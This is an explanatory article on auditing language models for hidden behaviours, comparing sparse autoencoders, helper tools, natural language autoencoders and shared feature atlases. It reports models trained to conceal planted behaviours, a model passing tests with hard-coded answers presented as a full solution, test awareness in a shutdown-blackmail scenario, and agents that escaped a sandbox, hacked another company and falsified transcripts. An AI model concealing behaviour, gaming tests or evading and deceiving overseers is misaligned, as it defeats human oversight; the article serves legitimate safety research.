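Testing on one target model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

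Each behaviour appears in four models. Two of them learned it from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to reveal the behaviour. One version of this training had the model imitate replies that revealed nothing. The other also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour, which made the model harder to audit.

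The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool ran the target on 50 general investigation prompts and listed the 50 strongest features on each token at layer 50. If each prompt had 20 tokens, the list would have 50,000 entries. A language model then judged whether the features on each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded the tokens where they didn't. This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove a token where one revealing feature appears among 49 about grammar.

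The table shows the success rates across all 56 models for chat alone and for some of the tools. The three best tools used a helper model that wrote many different inputs and returned all the target model's outputs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words are fixed, with a helper | 51.6% |
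| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs helped little on any type of target. The five tools that use activations averaged 46.9% success on the easiest targets, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models penalised for confessing, the same tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat.

The best tool may also have worked partly by recovering training data. Most of its gains came on models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Asking such a model to continue raw text is much like its training, so the model may write more of the incriminating documents.

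Features helped in one case. A target trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

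This target was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the SAE tool probably did better on it than it would on a new target.

### Why good evidence may not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without making the investigator more successful. When one target model was given a programming problem it couldn't solve, it wrote code that produced the expected answers for the test cases and presented it as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. Suspecting the cheating from this feature alone is much harder than seeing why the feature matters when one already suspects it.

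In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the target continue raw text, it never used that tool. Other tools distracted it. Steering targets towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Some of these results may improve with better investigators, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But a better investigator wouldn't help if the SAEs lacked the right features. Goodfire published them before these target models existed, so the SAEs couldn't have learned features for anything the hidden training added.

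Researchers at Anthropic have had similar difficulties in their audits. They usually start from a transcript in which a model behaved badly and look for the features that matter, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

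One possible remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole message and train an SAE on the averages. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token message gives 20,000 feature activations with an ordinary SAE and 50 with this one. In one example, a small open model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

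A language model that compared both kinds chose the averaged features as the better description of the whole message 77% of the time. But the averaged features were worse for picking the right message out of ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the other kind. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has two parts. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation $x$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

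$$\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but the information has to pass through text instead of a few feature strengths.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower reconstruction error. Suppose it writes three descriptions of the same activation, and their reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

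The verbaliser wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. The reconstructions then explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

The descriptions could produce a low reconstruction error without meaning what they seem to mean. The two parts could develop a private code in which an odd word choice stands for something unrelated. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

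The method helped find a cause that nobody had suspected. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

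This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. They write that they can hardly imagine what question would have led them to these examples with a tool for answering only specific questions.

### Does text work better than features?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs and SAEs in the auditing game. They trained both on general text that didn't include the Oxford documents. An auditor succeeded if it established that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

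Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but auditors didn't find one for the motive that connected them.

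Two parts of the setup made the task easier than a real audit. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its training had already covered the Oxford paper, while the SAE was trained only on general text. The researchers also used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When an NLA was trained at a later layer, its output included particular habits but not reward models. An auditor who suspected nothing wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might need to train several NLAs.

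An activation about chocolate may therefore sometimes trigger information about the Oxford paper stored in the verbaliser's own weights, even if the activation contains nothing about reward models. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, because a verbaliser that used only stored information should have mentioned the paper there too. Even if stored information played a part, the verbaliser's output could still have given the auditor a useful lead to check.

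### Suspicions that the model didn't write down

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. In the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, researchers could change this recognition only because they already suspected that the model recognised tests.

NLAs can also reveal that a model represents a scenario as a test, even if nobody asks about it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

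To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It also showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote in them that it suspected a test. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

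The percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test on one token in 1,000, $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$ of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rare there. The measure can also miss awareness, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found less than the model had openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long.

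The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. In six tests, steering the model towards recognising that it was being tested raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. In 11 tests, the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests, and the measure stayed the same or fell each time, although several of the differences were within the noise. They don't interpret the measure as how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and they note that a linear probe might also detect the model's awareness of a test.

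### Fluent descriptions can be false

A wrong feature label is at least short and easy to test, whereas an NLA description is a paragraph of specific statements, many of them false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly claimed that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Such errors were about equally common throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about general themes than about details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Removing a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any one statement.

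An auditor can check a statement about the text by reading the text. Statements about what the model was thinking are much harder to check, and they matter most in an audit. The verbaliser could also make its own inferences from an activation and describe something the original model never represented, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the most worrying possibility. SAEs are less exposed to this problem because they compute feature strengths with much simpler operations.

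Features are therefore useful for checking what an NLA suggests. In one case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers built an attribution graph and found features for "ends with 91" that were already active while the model was reading the problem. These features outweighed one for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

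The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point, rather than planned to deceive the user. An auditor who read only that description might have reported a much more serious problem.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. For transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

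### Comparing a model with its peers

An auditor can also look for unsuspected problems by comparing a model with similar ones. Ordinary dictionaries are poorly suited to this because each model has its own features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a shared dictionary built from four open models that read the same text. Each feature has a single strength $z_j$ across all four models but a separate direction in each model, so an auditor has to label it only once.

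To add a new model, Wu and Che keep the strengths fixed and learn only a matrix $D$ of directions for that model. The part of its activation $x$ that the shared features can't rebuild is

$$r = x - Dz$$

They then do a second, smaller analysis by training an SAE on this remainder. Its features should represent what the new model does differently. The strengths in $z$ come from the other four models, so an active shared feature isn't enough to show that the new model uses the concept. The auditor also has to check that the feature has a substantial direction in $D$, or test its effect with an intervention.

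Researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models to promote three odd causes: an invented dessert brand, the theory that planets move in epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Intervening on the remainder stopped the promotion in all six cases without affecting matched control prompts. In six paired runs across both models, the feature for the planted cause ranked first. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a dictionary shared by two models recovered it.

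These causes were narrow additions to a finished model, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may be easier to find than problems that develop gradually during training. Comparing a model with its earlier version can also work without a dictionary, as in Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based audits.

With no planted cause, the atlas pointed to a group of political features in Qwen 2.5 related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and limiting individual rights for public order. Steering along these features changed how often the model refused political requests and used law-and-order arguments, but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts.

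Wu and Che stress that this shows only how Qwen differs from the four other models. The remainder also doesn't consist entirely of real differences. The shared features left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, but they also left 31% to 41% unexplained in the four models used to build that dictionary. Some of what looks unusual about Qwen may therefore be present in all five models and missing only from the dictionary. An auditor could check this by training the second SAE on the other models' remainders too.

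### Who can run these audits?

In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research. This is partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI agents have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

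Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anyone with enough computing power can use these methods on open models. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. For closed models, auditors need the developer to give them access to the activations, and even investigators inside a company may not have that access.

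In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't run the main model involved. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation".

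The transcripts were also unreliable evidence, because the agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones. Activations recorded at the time might have helped show what the agents were trying to hide, but Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined them.

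Outside evaluators may get more access in future. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their safety claims. This would include testing whether monitors cover every internal use of AI agents and would detect an agent that went rogue. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.
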